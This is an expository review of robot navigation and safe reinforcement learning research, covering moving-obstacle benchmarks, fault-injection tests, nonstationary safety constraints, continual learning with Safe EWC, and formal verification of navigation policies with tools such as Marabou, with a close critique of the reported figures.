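A single lidar scan shows where the walls are but not which way they are moving. At five scans a second, the first and last of four scans are 0.6 seconds apart, and a wall at 1 to 1.4 m/s moves 60 to 84 cm in that time. A policy with memory can use this change in position to decide whether to wait. The 82% success rate came from a recurrent network. A transformer had done best among fixed obstacles but succeeded in only 33% of runs with moving walls, evidently because it didn't learn to use its memory. Its results also varied widely between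 training runs.

Memory made almost no difference among the moving boxes, where the best policy with memory succeeded in 52% of runs and the policy without it in 50%. The policy without memory drove on until a box was close and then dodged it, which worked about as well as predicting the box's path.

Both the simulated and physical courses test whether a frozen policy can handle motion that a single scan can't show. The obstacles move at speeds within the range used in training, so the courses don't test whether the policy can handle motion unlike anything it was trained on. The robot's response to commands also stays the same throughout.

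The BARN Challenge has simulated courses with moving obstacles, called DynaBARN. In 2025, the organisers ran every entry on them without counting the results towards the ranking. The best score was 0.1125, for KAIST's reinforcement learning policy, followed by 0.1042 for the classical planner from RobotiXX. No other team scored above 0.03, although several had scored more than 0.45 among fixed obstacles. Most teams had not prepared their software for moving obstacles, so the low scores don't measure how well their methods could work.

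The 2025 finals also included physical moving obstacles for the first time. After each course of boxes, the robot had to cross an area where 6 to 10 small round robots drove at up to 0.5 m/s. Hitting one was not penalised, and visibly avoiding one reduced the recorded time by 5%. Most robots failed before reaching this area, and some that reached it encountered no moving obstacles on the way to the goal. The organisers awarded the time reduction only five times in the competition, too few to compare the teams.

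In 2026, there was no such area, and teams could opt out of the simulated DynaBARN test, so a score of zero that year may mean that a team didn't take part. Only Team Robo scored higher, with 0.1236. It was also the only team that had designed its planner for moving obstacles. The planner tracked up to ten of them and predicted their positions over the next two seconds. Because so few teams took an interest, the organisers plan to use only fixed obstacles for the foreseeable future.

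## Experiments that change the conditions on purpose

The courses in the BARN Challenge are new to the robot, but its motors, its sensors and the floor stay the same. Other researchers change conditions like these on purpose. Some run a frozen policy at several settings of friction, load, delay or noise. Some change the conditions between runs, so that one run does little to predict the next. Others damage and repair a robot while it is still learning, which also lets them measure forgetting.

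### Worse sensors and slower controls

In *NavRL++*, Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026) trained a navigation policy for drones and four-legged robots in a clean simulator, then froze it and added faults. The test area was 40 m square, with 300 to 400 fixed obstacles and 60 to 100 moving ones. The moving obstacles travelled at up to 1.5 m/s and changed direction at random.

Perception failures lowered the success rate the most, by more than 5% at every obstacle density. Noisy inputs, delays and an inaccurate response to commands each lowered it by about 1% to 3%. All the faults together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% at the highest density. This is roughly the sum of the separate losses, so testing one fault at a time would have given a fair estimate of the combined effect.

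The team then trained some policies further with the faults switched on. The table shows average success rates with the faults present, over courses with and without moving obstacles:

| Network | Clean training only | Further training with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 92.9% | 77.3% |
| Short history of observations | 90.5% | 94.1% |

Practice with faults helped only the network with a history, which fits the argument that varied training works better when a policy has memory. Oddly, the other network's success rate fell from about 99% to 69% on courses with only fixed obstacles, but hardly changed on courses that also had moving obstacles. If the network had become too cautious, it should have done worse on both, so something may have gone wrong in that training run.

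Xu, Jin and Shimada also varied how often the final policy issued commands. Among moving obstacles, it succeeded in 88.3% of trials at 50 commands a second, 82.5% at five and 72.9% at two. If a robot moves at 2 m/s towards an obstacle approaching at 1.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1.75 m between commands at the lowest rate and by 7 cm at the highest.

The robot's success rate among moving obstacles fell from 88.3% to 81.1% when its speed limit was lowered from 2 to 1.5 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, the robot can no longer outrun the fastest obstacles. It still succeeded in 99.8% of trials with only fixed obstacles, so running out of time probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

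The team also tested the policy in a second simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot mass. Among moving obstacles, it succeeded in 94%, 85% and 81% of trials at the three densities, close to its rates in the original simulator. With 100 trials per density, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The result is reassuring overall, but because many properties changed at once, it doesn't show the policy's limits for any one of them, such as how much extra weight the robot could carry.

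All these figures are success rates, so they don't show how many of the failed trials ended in a collision.

### Tests that record contact

*Unified Planning-Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability* (2026) reports collision rates for a simulated underwater robot at different numbers of fixed obstacles and different numbers and speeds of moving obstacles. Across 40 combinations of these settings, all of low to moderate difficulty, the robot succeeded in an average of 82.8% of runs and collided in 1.1%. The remaining 16% presumably ended with the robot stuck or out of time.

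The overall average collision rate was 1.1%, but 38 of the 40 combinations had no collisions. If each combination counts equally, the other two must have averaged 22%.

Performance dropped most when many obstacles moved at 3 m/s, five times the robot's top speed. Larger safety distances could bring the collision rate back to zero, but then the robot took more detours and got stuck more often. The test changed only the obstacles, not how the robot responded to commands.

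*RAVEN* (2026) adds a delay of 0.06 seconds to the commands of a simulated humanoid robot. Its policy decides how much space to leave around each obstacle, and a conventional planner finds the route. With the delay, the robot's *penetration depth*, the distance by which it overlapped an obstacle, was 3 cm. The robot's average speed was about 0.8 m/s, so it moved almost 5 cm during the delay. A policy that issued the movement commands directly had a penetration depth of zero. The comparison covers only one delay, so it doesn't show how much longer the delay could be before that policy also hit an obstacle.

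*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compared two policies on a physical walking robot that had no obstacles to avoid. One policy was trained with a friction coefficient of 1.0 and the other with values between 0.6 and 1.0. The researchers recorded how far the robot's torso tilted as it walked on a smooth, slippery floor. When walking backwards, the robot slipped with both policies, even the one trained with friction as low as 0.6. On carpet, the two policies were hard to distinguish.

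None of the navigation studies described here reports collision rates at several levels of friction, load, delay or noise. For the boat, such a test could keep the policy, rocks and starting points fixed and add weight one kilogram at a time. The result would be the load at which collisions become common, which an owner needs to know before fitting a heavier battery.

### Traffic that changes between episodes

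*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, September 2026) tests what happens as conditions change more often. A simulated car has to merge onto a motorway. The conditions, or *context*, include the density of the traffic, how aggressively others drive and the noise in the car's observations. The context is fixed during each episode, then stays the same for the next one with probability $p_{\text{stay}}$ and otherwise changes. On average, a context lasts $1/(1-p_{\text{stay}})$ episodes, which is 20 episodes when $p_{\text{stay}}$ is 0.95 and two when it is 0.5.

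Each cell gives the collision rate followed by the reward, averaged over three seeds:

| $p_{\text{stay}}$ | DQN alone | DQN with safety mechanism | PPO alone | PPO with safety mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.55% / 15.4 | 0.21% / 15.9 | 5.44% / 12.4 | 0.21% / 13.9 |
| 0.95 | 9.34% / 14.5 | 0.12% / 13.7 | 5.72% / 13.1 | 0.28% / 13.7 |
| 0.85 | 9.90% / 13.9 | 0.74% / 13.9 | 10.95% / 12.4 | 0.31% / 13.9 |
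| 0.70 | 18.83% / 11.2 | 0.20% / 12.6 | 16.21% / 9.7 | 0.21% / 10.9 |
| 0.50 | 19.12% / 9.0 | 0.95% / 8.8 | 16.56% / 7.8 | 0.20% / 9.0 |

Without the safety mechanism, collisions more than tripled as switching became more frequent. With it, they stayed below 1%.

It is less clear why faster switching should cause more collisions. Suppose a frozen policy collides in 5% of episodes in light traffic and 20% in dense traffic, and each kind of traffic is equally common in the long run. The policy then collides in 12.5% of episodes overall, whether the traffic changes every two episodes or every twenty. Conditions also never change during an episode, so the car never has to handle a switch halfway through a merge.

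There are two other possible explanations. The car meets only one context at $p_{\text{stay}} = 1$, and that context may be easy, whereas faster switching in a short test exposes the car to more of the difficult ones. Alternatively, the agents may still have been learning, and the frequent changes disrupted this. Tomashevskiy labels the results a "training summary", which makes the second explanation plausible. Testing frozen policies separately in each context would help to settle the question.

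### How the car anticipates danger

The safety mechanism works in four steps:

1. At the start of an episode, a recurrent network reads a short sequence of states and actions and summarises the context as a list of numbers, typically 8 to 32.
2. A second network uses the contexts of past episodes to forecast those of at least the next ten. Around each forecast, the program draws a region just large enough to have contained a chosen share, $1-\alpha$, of recent contexts.
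3. A third network makes a cautious prediction of the car's safety margin over the next $n$ time steps. The true margin should fall below this prediction with a probability of only $q$.
4. At every time step, the program samples many sequences of steering, throttle and braking, and simulates where each would take the car. It rejects any sequence whose predicted margin falls below a minimum $\epsilon$ for some context in the region. From the rest, it picks the one with the best progress and smoothness and carries out its first action. If none is left, the car typically brakes and stays in its lane.

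The safety margin at time $t$ is

$$d_t = \min_j \big(\text{dist}_j - (d_0 + h v_t)\big),$$

where $\text{dist}_j$ is the distance to vehicle $j$, $v_t$ is the car's speed, and $d_0$ and $h$ are constants. With $d_0 = 5$ m and $h = 1$ s, for example, a car at 20 m/s needs 25 m of space. If the nearest vehicle is 32 m away, the margin is 7 m.

In the fourth step of the published procedure, the program samples its own action sequences and chooses among them, with no stated role for the learned policy. This would explain why DQN and PPO have almost the same collision rate at several settings when the mechanism is on. Their rewards differ, so the policy presumably has some influence, for example by suggesting sequences. But the low collision rates are mostly evidence about a planner that uses learned predictions, and they don't show that the policies themselves became safer.

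Tomashevskiy proves that the margin stays at or above $\epsilon$ for the next $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$1 - \alpha - nq,$$

provided that the region contains the true context as often as intended, the predictions of the margin are equally reliable, and a safe sequence exists. With $\alpha = q = 0.05$ and $n = 10$, the guaranteed probability is only 45%. Reaching 99% requires much smaller values, such as $\alpha = 0.005$ and $q = 0.0005$, and even then the bound allows up to a 10% chance of a violation over 100 steps. The guarantee is therefore far weaker than the collision rates in the table might suggest.

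The procedure also differs from the proof. The context doesn't change within an episode, and the proof uses only the current episode's context. But the program uses the forecast for the $k$th episode ahead for the $k$th time step ahead. It is hard to see why a forecast for ten episodes ahead should make the car safer in the next few seconds.

### Where the improvement comes from

Tomashevskiy tested simpler versions of the mechanism at $p_{\text{stay}} = 0.7$, averaged over DQN and PPO:

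| Version | Collision rate | Reward | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed safety rule | 6.72% | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Rule that depends on the current context | 2.74% | 10.9 | 16.3 |
| Forecasts, without a calibrated region | 2.03% | 10.5 | 15.8 |
| Complete mechanism | 0.21% | 11.7 | 13.8 |

The fixed rule accounted for more than 60% of the total reduction. Adapting the rule to the current traffic accounted for most of the rest, while forecasts on their own lowered the rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The calibrated region contributed more than the forecasts, perhaps because checking several possible contexts makes the car drive more cautiously.

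With the complete mechanism, the car collided least but had the smallest minimum distance. It apparently used narrow gaps without touching anyone, so its near misses should be checked separately.

Reward fell with the safety mechanism in only two of the ten comparisons in the main table, by 6% and 2%, both with DQN. A crash ends the car's progress, so preventing crashes can offset any reward lost to the mechanism. Even with the mechanism, though, DQN's reward fell from 15.9 to 8.8 as contexts changed more often.

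According to a summary table, the mechanism also reduced collisions on three other road layouts. But the table's "highway" row contains the averages of the merging results, 11.76% without the mechanism and 0.34% with it, while the "merge" row contains 14.76% and 1.88%. At least one label or set of numbers must be wrong.

The variation between seeds is also surprisingly small. At $p_{\text{stay}} = 1$, DQN with the mechanism had a collision rate of 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.005 percentage points across the three seeds. If the rate counts independent episodes, a spread this small would normally require about 840,000 episodes per seed, even if the three networks were identical. Tomashevskiy doesn't define the rate, which may count time steps instead.

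### Two earlier studies by the same author

Tomashevskiy, of McMaster University in Canada, is also the sole author of two related studies from May and July 2026. All three use the same simulated merge, so they don't confirm one another as results from separate teams would.

The May study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, compares a fixed safety rule with three adaptive ones. The first changes requirements such as the following distance according to current and predicted traffic. The second becomes stricter if conditions seem likely to change faster than the agent can adapt. The third spreads a budget for unsafe events over the remaining time. With 10 units left for 100 steps, the agent may use 0.1 per step, or less if the predicted conditions look dangerous.

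| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety rule | 165.10 | 177.6 |
| Fixed rule | 4.76 | 119.5 |
| All three adaptive rules | 1.55 | 109.7 |

The fixed rule accounted for 98% of the total reduction in violations. Adaptation removed two thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by a further 8%. In all, reward fell by 38%, whereas in the September study safety usually didn't reduce it. Safety around moving traffic can evidently lower the reward a lot or very little, depending on how the designer implements it.

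The program that detects the context also reads it directly from the simulator, an advantage the adaptive rules would not have on a physical car. The experiment therefore tests ways of responding to a known change, not the car's ability to notice one.

The reported spread is a problem, as it was in the September study. Tomashevskiy defines the violation count as the number of unsafe time steps in a run and gives 1.55 ± 0.01 as the mean and standard deviation over 30 runs. Whole numbers with a mean of 1.55 have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5, so either each run's figure is an average or the reported spread is wrong.

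In the July study, *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, conditions can change at every time step while a DQN agent learns. The method forecasts the context ten updates ahead and measures how far it will move from the present one. It divides this distance, $A_t$, by $C$, an estimate of the largest change from which the agent has safely recovered in the past. If the ratio $\rho_t = A_t/C$ exceeds 1, the limit on predicted risk falls from $\tau_0$ to

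$$\tau_0 - \lambda(\rho_t - 1),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method reacts. One version replaces any action above this limit with a safer one. Another leaves the actions alone but deducts a penalty from the reward, and the full method does both.

The table gives the share of unsafe time steps, averaged over ten seeds, with a 50% chance of a switch at every step:

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
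|---|---|---|---|
| DQN alone | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Reward penalty | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Replacing unsafe actions | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The aim was to reduce bursts of unsafe behaviour just after a change, but the test can't isolate them. Conditions last two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after a switch contain about 500 more switches. Ordinary DQN had nearly the same violation rate in this early period as later. Conditions also have only about a 0.1% chance of staying the same for ten steps, so a forecast that far ahead can be little better than a guess unless the switches follow a pattern.

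The table's last column gives the highest rate in any period of 1,000 steps, and the first gives the average rate over many such periods. The highest rate cannot be lower than the average, yet it is lower in the rows for the reward penalty and for replacing unsafe actions. The study also does not report rewards, so the agent may have become safer by making less progress. Until someone resolves these problems, the July results are weak evidence that the method works.

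### Learning with missing legs

Coursey and colleagues gave their robots much more time between changes. One of their benchmarks uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions. It earns reward for speed but should stay below 3.21 m/s. Every million steps, the researchers change which legs it has, in this order: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. Each condition returns at least once, so the researchers can measure what the robot has forgotten.

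A second benchmark does the same with a four-legged robot called Ant, which loses either its front or its back legs and has a speed limit of 2.62 m/s. In the third, a robot arm turns off a tap, presses a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the series. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and each task lasts two million steps.

For the runners, each step above the speed limit costs 1. For the arm, the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side costs 90 per step. The total cost of a task is

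$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ are the costs recorded during training and $N$ is the number of times the task occurs. If the record includes every step, a total of 7,368 for a runner means that it broke the limit on 0.7% of the million steps in an average visit.

Forgetting compares the reward at the end of one visit with the reward at the start of the next:

$$\text{forgetting} = r_{\text{final}} - r_{\text{immediate}}.$$

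Both rewards are averages over 20 episodes. Coursey and colleagues divide the result by the total improvement during learning so that tasks can be compared. Suppose an intact runner improves its reward from 0 to 2,000, loses a leg, gets it back and then earns 1,500. Its normalised forgetting is $500/2{,}000 = 0.25$. A negative value means that the robot earned more after the original conditions returned than it did before they changed, because something it learned in between was useful.

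### How Safe EWC protects old skills

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) reduces forgetting by making it costly to change weights that were important for earlier tasks. Coursey and colleagues added a safety penalty and called the result Safe EWC. It works as follows:

1. In every task, the robot learns with PPO, but from a modified reward, $r - \beta c$, with $\beta = 5$. Just above its speed limit, the runner earns about 3 for speed and loses 5. Ignoring the small penalty for large movements, speeding would pay only above about 8.2 m/s.
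2. When a task ends, the algorithm saves the weights $\theta^*$. It then uses the last episode to estimate how important each weight was:
$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\theta^*}(a_n \mid s_n)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2.$$
Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would strongly affect the probability of the robot's actions.
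3. In later tasks, the algorithm adds a penalty to PPO's training loss for moving away from the saved weights:
$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$
4. After each task, it saves another set of weights and importances, and from then on adds a penalty for that task too.

For example, suppose $\lambda = 1$ and two weights each move by 0.2. If their importances are 10 and 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.002. The network can therefore learn a new gait mostly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one. As the penalties accumulate, fewer weights remain free to change.

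Coursey and colleagues also tried putting the safety penalty in the training loss instead of the reward. The results matched those of EWC without a safety penalty to the last digit. They suggest that the penalty was too weak compared with the other terms. A more likely reason is that the recorded costs don't depend on the current weights, so adding them to the loss has no effect on how the weights change.

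Another variant gives less protection to weights that were important in unsafe situations, so that the network might forget its unsafe behavior. Its cost on HalfCheetah was 6,294, only slightly lower than the 6,423 of ordinary EWC, which suggests that forgetting unsafe behavior isn't enough for the network to learn safe behavior.

### Does safety cause forgetting?

Coursey and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and concluded that staying safe conflicts with remembering earlier learning. CPO, a constrained method, limits each update according to its expected cost. CPPO-PID adjusts the weight of the cost during training, as PPO-Lagrangian does, but uses a feedback controller.

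| Method | HalfCheetah: forgetting / cost | Ant: forgetting / cost | Arm: forgetting / cost / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 / 7,368 | 0.022 / 9,181 | 0.440 / 112,210 / 89% |
| PPO with EWC | 0.242 / 6,423 | 0.008 / 11,062 | 0.366 / 130,253 / 88% |
| CPO | 0.588 / 496 | 0.303 / 886 | 0.560 / 68,818 / 85% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.284 / 831 | 0.001 / 1,010 | 0.025 / 55,758 / 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 0.242 / 577 | 0.013 / 801 | −0.618 / 18,057 / 1% |
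| Safe EWC | 0.180 / 393 | 0.051 / 312 | 0.070 / 25,014 / 14% |

On HalfCheetah, the evidence for a conflict between safety and retention comes mainly from CPO, which was much safer than PPO but forgot more than twice as much. CPPO-PID cut the safety cost by 92% and forgot exactly as much as PPO. Unlike the other methods, CPO builds on an older algorithm, TRPO, so its forgetting may come from TRPO rather than the safety constraint. Testing TRPO without the constraint would show which is responsible.

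CPPO-PID's result on HalfCheetah is better evidence against the conflict than PPO-Lagrangian's result on Ant, even though PPO-Lagrangian combined a low cost with almost no forgetting. On Ant, most methods approached their best performance only towards the end of the sequence, and practice under one condition often improved performance under the others, which hid any forgetting. On HalfCheetah, most methods mastered each condition on the first visit, so later forgetting was easier to detect.

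Safe EWC had the lowest average cost on both HalfCheetah and Ant, but its advantage is uncertain. On HalfCheetah, its average cost was 393 with a standard deviation of 452, while CPO's was 496 with a standard deviation of 110. Safe EWC also earned 22% less reward than PPO, and its forgetting was slightly higher on Ant. The table gives no standard deviations for forgetting, so the difference between 0.180 and 0.242 could be due to chance.

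With the arm, the conflict is mainly between safety and completing the task. The safest methods rarely succeeded, so they had learned little that they could forget. Safe EWC succeeded in 14% of attempts. Its penalty of 5 per degree of tilt subtracts 450 from the reward for every step the mug lies on its side, so the arm may have learned to avoid both the mug and the target. A smaller penalty might have worked better, but the same value had to be used for both speeding and spilling coffee.

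CPO succeeded in 85% of attempts, but its cost jumped when the task changed from the tap to the button, and again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug never changed. This is the most relevant result for a navigating robot because it suggests that learning a new task can disturb safe behaviour the robot had already learned. The forgetting score does not reflect this because it measures only reward or task success.

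### From speed limits to collisions

A speed limit is a convenient safety rule for an experiment but a poor substitute for avoiding obstacles. A boat that forgets how to steer in a current hits the rocks, whereas a runner that forgets how to run becomes slower and therefore safer. One method that replayed old experiences had a cost of only 667 on HalfCheetah, largely because it barely learned to run. Speeding is also reversible, because the runner can slow down at the next step with no harm done.

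The mug is closer to a real obstacle, but even there the episode continues after a spill, and in theory the arm can stand the mug up again. All three benchmarks constrain the average cost. Coursey and colleagues leave open the problem of rules that a robot must never break.

Safe EWC also relies on announced task changes to decide when to save the weights. If it missed a change, it might protect the wrong weights. In *Action Flow Matching for Continual Robot Learning* (2025), a simulated Jackal robot drives around a track, and after 15% of the waypoints its response to commands changes sharply without warning. The robot has to detect the change from its own motion and update a learned model of its dynamics before it can finish the course. A safety benchmark could add walls to this test and count how many times the robot hits them after the change and before it recovers.

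The time needed to adapt is another obstacle. A runner gets a million steps to adjust to a missing leg, which would take the boat about 28 hours at ten commands a second. Safe EWC had the lowest average cost on HalfCheetah, at 393 speeding violations. If each violation were contact with a rock instead, the boat would spend 393 steps against the rocks every time the conditions changed.

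## Proving that a network obeys a rule, or finding where it does not

A policy can pass thousands of test runs and still react dangerously to a combination of readings that none of them included. *Formal verification* tries to address this by treating the trained network as a mathematical function and using a program called a *verifier* to check a rule for every input in a chosen range. One check is enough for a frozen policy, as long as the rule still fits the robot. If the policy keeps learning, the old result no longer applies, because every update produces a new network.

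### Queries and answers

A *safety property* is a rule of the form "if the inputs lie in this range, the output must satisfy this condition". For a small wheeled robot, the rule might be that it must not drive forward if an obstacle is less than 18.5 cm ahead and the other directions are clear.

To check a property, researchers write a query in two parts. The precondition $P$ limits the inputs to the chosen range. The postcondition $Q$ is the rule's negation, so it describes the outputs that would break the rule. The verifier then searches for an input $x$ that satisfies

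$$P(x) \wedge Q(N(x)),$$

where $N(x)$ is the network's output. There are two possible results, apart from running out of time or memory:

- **SAT** (satisfiable): the verifier has found such an input. This input is a *counterexample*, and the network breaks the rule.
- **UNSAT** (unsatisfiable): no such input exists, so the network obeys the rule everywhere in the range.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An UNSAT result, which means that no counterexample exists, is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs, so the user has to trust the verifier.

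### Passing ranges through a network

*Interval arithmetic* is the simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs. It carries a lower and an upper bound through the network instead of a single number. Most of the networks discussed here consist of weighted sums and ReLU units. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. For example, if $z = 2a - 3b + 1$, with $a$ in $[0, 1]$ and $b$ in $[0.2, 0.4]$, the lowest possible value of $z$ is $0 - 1.2 + 1 = -0.2$ and the highest is $2 - 0.6 + 1 = 2.4$. The ReLU unit then turns $[-0.2, 2.4]$ into $[0, 2.4]$.

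After the last layer, the method gives an interval for each output or for the difference between two outputs. If the interval for the "forward" score minus the "left" score is entirely below zero, the network never chooses "forward" for inputs in the range being checked.

The trouble is that interval arithmetic forgets where numbers came from. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ in $[0, 1]$ and the output

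$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The true output is always 0. But each ReLU unit has the interval $[0, 1]$, so interval arithmetic gives $[0 - 1,\ 1 - 0] = [-1, 1]$ for their difference. An output of 1 would require $x$ to be 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

This overestimation can cause false alarms but not false proofs, because the true outputs always lie inside the interval. If the rule is that $y$ must stay below 0.3, the interval $[-1, 1]$ neither proves the rule nor provides a counterexample.

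Splitting the input range tightens the bounds. For $x$ in $[0, 0.5]$, both units lie in $[0, 0.5]$, so their difference lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The other half, $[0.5, 1]$, gives the same bounds, which are still too wide to prove the rule. Four pieces give $[-0.25, 0.25]$, which proves it. In general, $n$ equal pieces give $[-1/n, 1/n]$, so no number of splits would prove a rule that $y$ must never exceed 0. The number of boxes to check also grows quickly with more inputs. Four pieces for each of nine inputs make $4^9 = 262{,}144$ boxes.

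### Exact solvers and better bounds

A ReLU unit is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. An exact solver uses this because the network is linear once every unit's mode is fixed. Linear programming can then find an input that breaks the rule or prove that none exists. In the tiny network, both units are active for every $x$ in $[0, 1]$, so the output is $x - x = 0$ and the solver finishes without splitting the range.

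A network with 32 ReLU units has up to $2^{32}$ combinations of modes, about 4.3 billion. Solvers avoid most of them by first calculating bounds that rule out one of the modes for many units. Marabou, a widely used solver, works this way. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it began as a new implementation of Reluplex, an older method. Marabou is *complete*, meaning it would answer every query about a ReLU network given unlimited time and memory.

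Many newer verifiers put more effort into the bounds. A leading one, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit by straight lines instead of constants, so it remembers how the unit depends on the input. If $z$ can lie anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, for example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies below the line $(z+1)/2$ and above any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For the tiny network with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the upper bound is

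$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{x}{2} = 0.5,$$

half of what interval arithmetic gives. Splitting at $x = 0$ fixes the mode of both units and gives exactly 0. Bounding, splitting the undecided cases and bounding again is called *branch and bound*. As *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains, graphics processors can work on many of these cases in parallel.

### 780 policies with high success rates

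*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) used Marabou to choose between policies that looked equally good in training. The policies controlled a Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled research robot. Each policy received the target's direction and distance, along with seven lidar readings taken 30 degrees apart, each measuring distances of up to 1 m. At each step, the robot could move 5 cm forward or turn 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

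The team trained 260 policies with each of three algorithms: DDQN, PPO and Reinforce, an older method that adjusts the policy directly without PPO's limit on each update. They ran each algorithm with 52 random seeds and kept five policies from each run, saved after different amounts of training. All 780 policies had reached the target in at least 96% of training episodes.

They checked six properties for each policy, which makes 4,680 queries. Three concern collisions. The robot must not drive forward if there is an obstacle directly ahead, 30 degrees to the left or 30 degrees to the right, at a distance of 13.5 to 18.5 cm from the lidar. For the obstacle directly ahead, the query is:

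- $P$: the front reading is between 0.135 and 0.185 m, the other six are between 0.2 and 1 m, and the target is some distance away in any direction.
- $Q$: "forward" has a higher score than "left" and "right".

The lower limit of 13.5 cm comes from the robot's size. A step forward from 18.5 cm takes the robot to that limit, so a forward command at any shorter distance leads to a collision within two steps.

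The other three properties concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, whether alternately right and left, always left, or always right. A robot in such a loop hits nothing but never reaches its target.

The table shows how many of the 260 policies per algorithm broke each rule. The numbers in brackets are queries without an answer.

| Rule broken | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
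| Collision ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision ahead and to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision ahead and to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Turning right and left forever | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Circling left forever | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Circling right forever | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision property and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The two that passed were both trained with PPO. A success rate of 96% or more was almost no help in predicting which policies would pass.

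The two remaining policies differed in how close they would go to obstacles. Amir and colleagues repeated a query with different distances and found that one policy might drive forward with an obstacle slightly more than 42 cm ahead, while the other never did so with an obstacle closer than 88 cm. The more cautious policy may fail to reach a target close to a wall.

PPO had the fewest collision violations, but comparing the algorithms needs care. The 780 policies came from only 156 training runs, so they are not independent. For the full circles, Amir and colleagues report violation rates of 44.8% for DDQN, 30.7% for Reinforce and 12.4% for PPO, counting only queries that returned an answer. More than half of the DDQN queries returned none, so the true DDQN rate could be between 22% and 73%.

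Longer training did not always make a policy safer. The team found 21 cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO in which a network obeyed a rule against circling and a later network from the same run broke it. This is a reason to repeat the check after any further training, even if the success rate stays high.

### Matching the turn to the lidar

A collision query needs only one decision by the network, but a loop involves several decisions in a row, and the readings at each step depend on the step before. Without a map, it is hard to predict what the robot will sense after it moves.

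Amir and colleagues got around this by making the turning angle equal to the angle between two lidar beams. If the seven readings from left to right are

$$(l_1, l_2, l_3, l_4, l_5, l_6, l_7)$$

and the robot turns 30 degrees to the right, the next readings are

$$(l_2, l_3, l_4, l_5, l_6, l_7, l_8).$$

Six distances shift by one beam, and only $l_8$ is new. The target's distance stays the same, and its direction changes by 30°.

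For the loop of alternating turns, the query contains two copies of the network, linked by these equations. The first copy must choose "right" and the second "left". The robot then faces its original direction and gets the same readings as before. Since the network is deterministic, the robot repeats the two turns forever.

A full circle takes 12 turns, so the query needs 12 copies of the network, one for each turn. The copies have 108 inputs in total, but if nothing around the robot moves, 14 numbers determine them all: 12 distances, one for each direction, and the target's direction and distance. This reduces the search considerably, but the 12 copies still contain 384 ReLU units, compared with 32 for a single decision. Collision queries usually took seconds, two-step queries took minutes and 12-step queries took hours. About 29% of the 12-step queries reached the 12-hour limit, but none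 of the collision or two-step queries did.

The method works only for turns on the spot. A step forward changes all the distances in ways that depend on the shape of the obstacles, so these queries can't detect a robot that drives around a table forever.

The loops also depend on exact repetition. In one of the team's simulated examples, the robot alternates between right and left forever. A second example is almost identical but adds an obstacle 30 degrees to the robot's left. This changes the readings, so the robot avoids the loop and reaches the target. Noise in a physical lidar would also change the readings and might free a robot from a loop. Reinforce and PPO policies normally choose their commands partly at random, but the team made them always take the highest-scoring command. With the randomness left in, many of these policies would probably break out of a loop eventually.

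### A faster search that misses violations

Gradient search looks for counterexamples using less computation. It starts with one input, calculates how each number in it affects the scores, and changes the numbers slightly to favour the forbidden command. It repeats this until the network breaks the rule or the search reaches a limit. It can't return UNSAT, because a failed search doesn't prove that no counterexample exists.

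Amir and colleagues ran a gradient method on all the collision queries:

| Algorithm | Found by Marabou | Found by gradient search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 765 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 761 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 600 | 345 | 58% |
| All | 2,126 | 1,421 | 67% |

Someone relying on gradient search would have missed a third of the violations and wrongly preferred some policies. But the search was weak. It started only once, from the middle of the input range, and took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could change each input by at most 0.4. The target's direction runs from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5, so the search never reached directions below 0.1 or above 0.9. More steps and several starting points would probably have found more violations.

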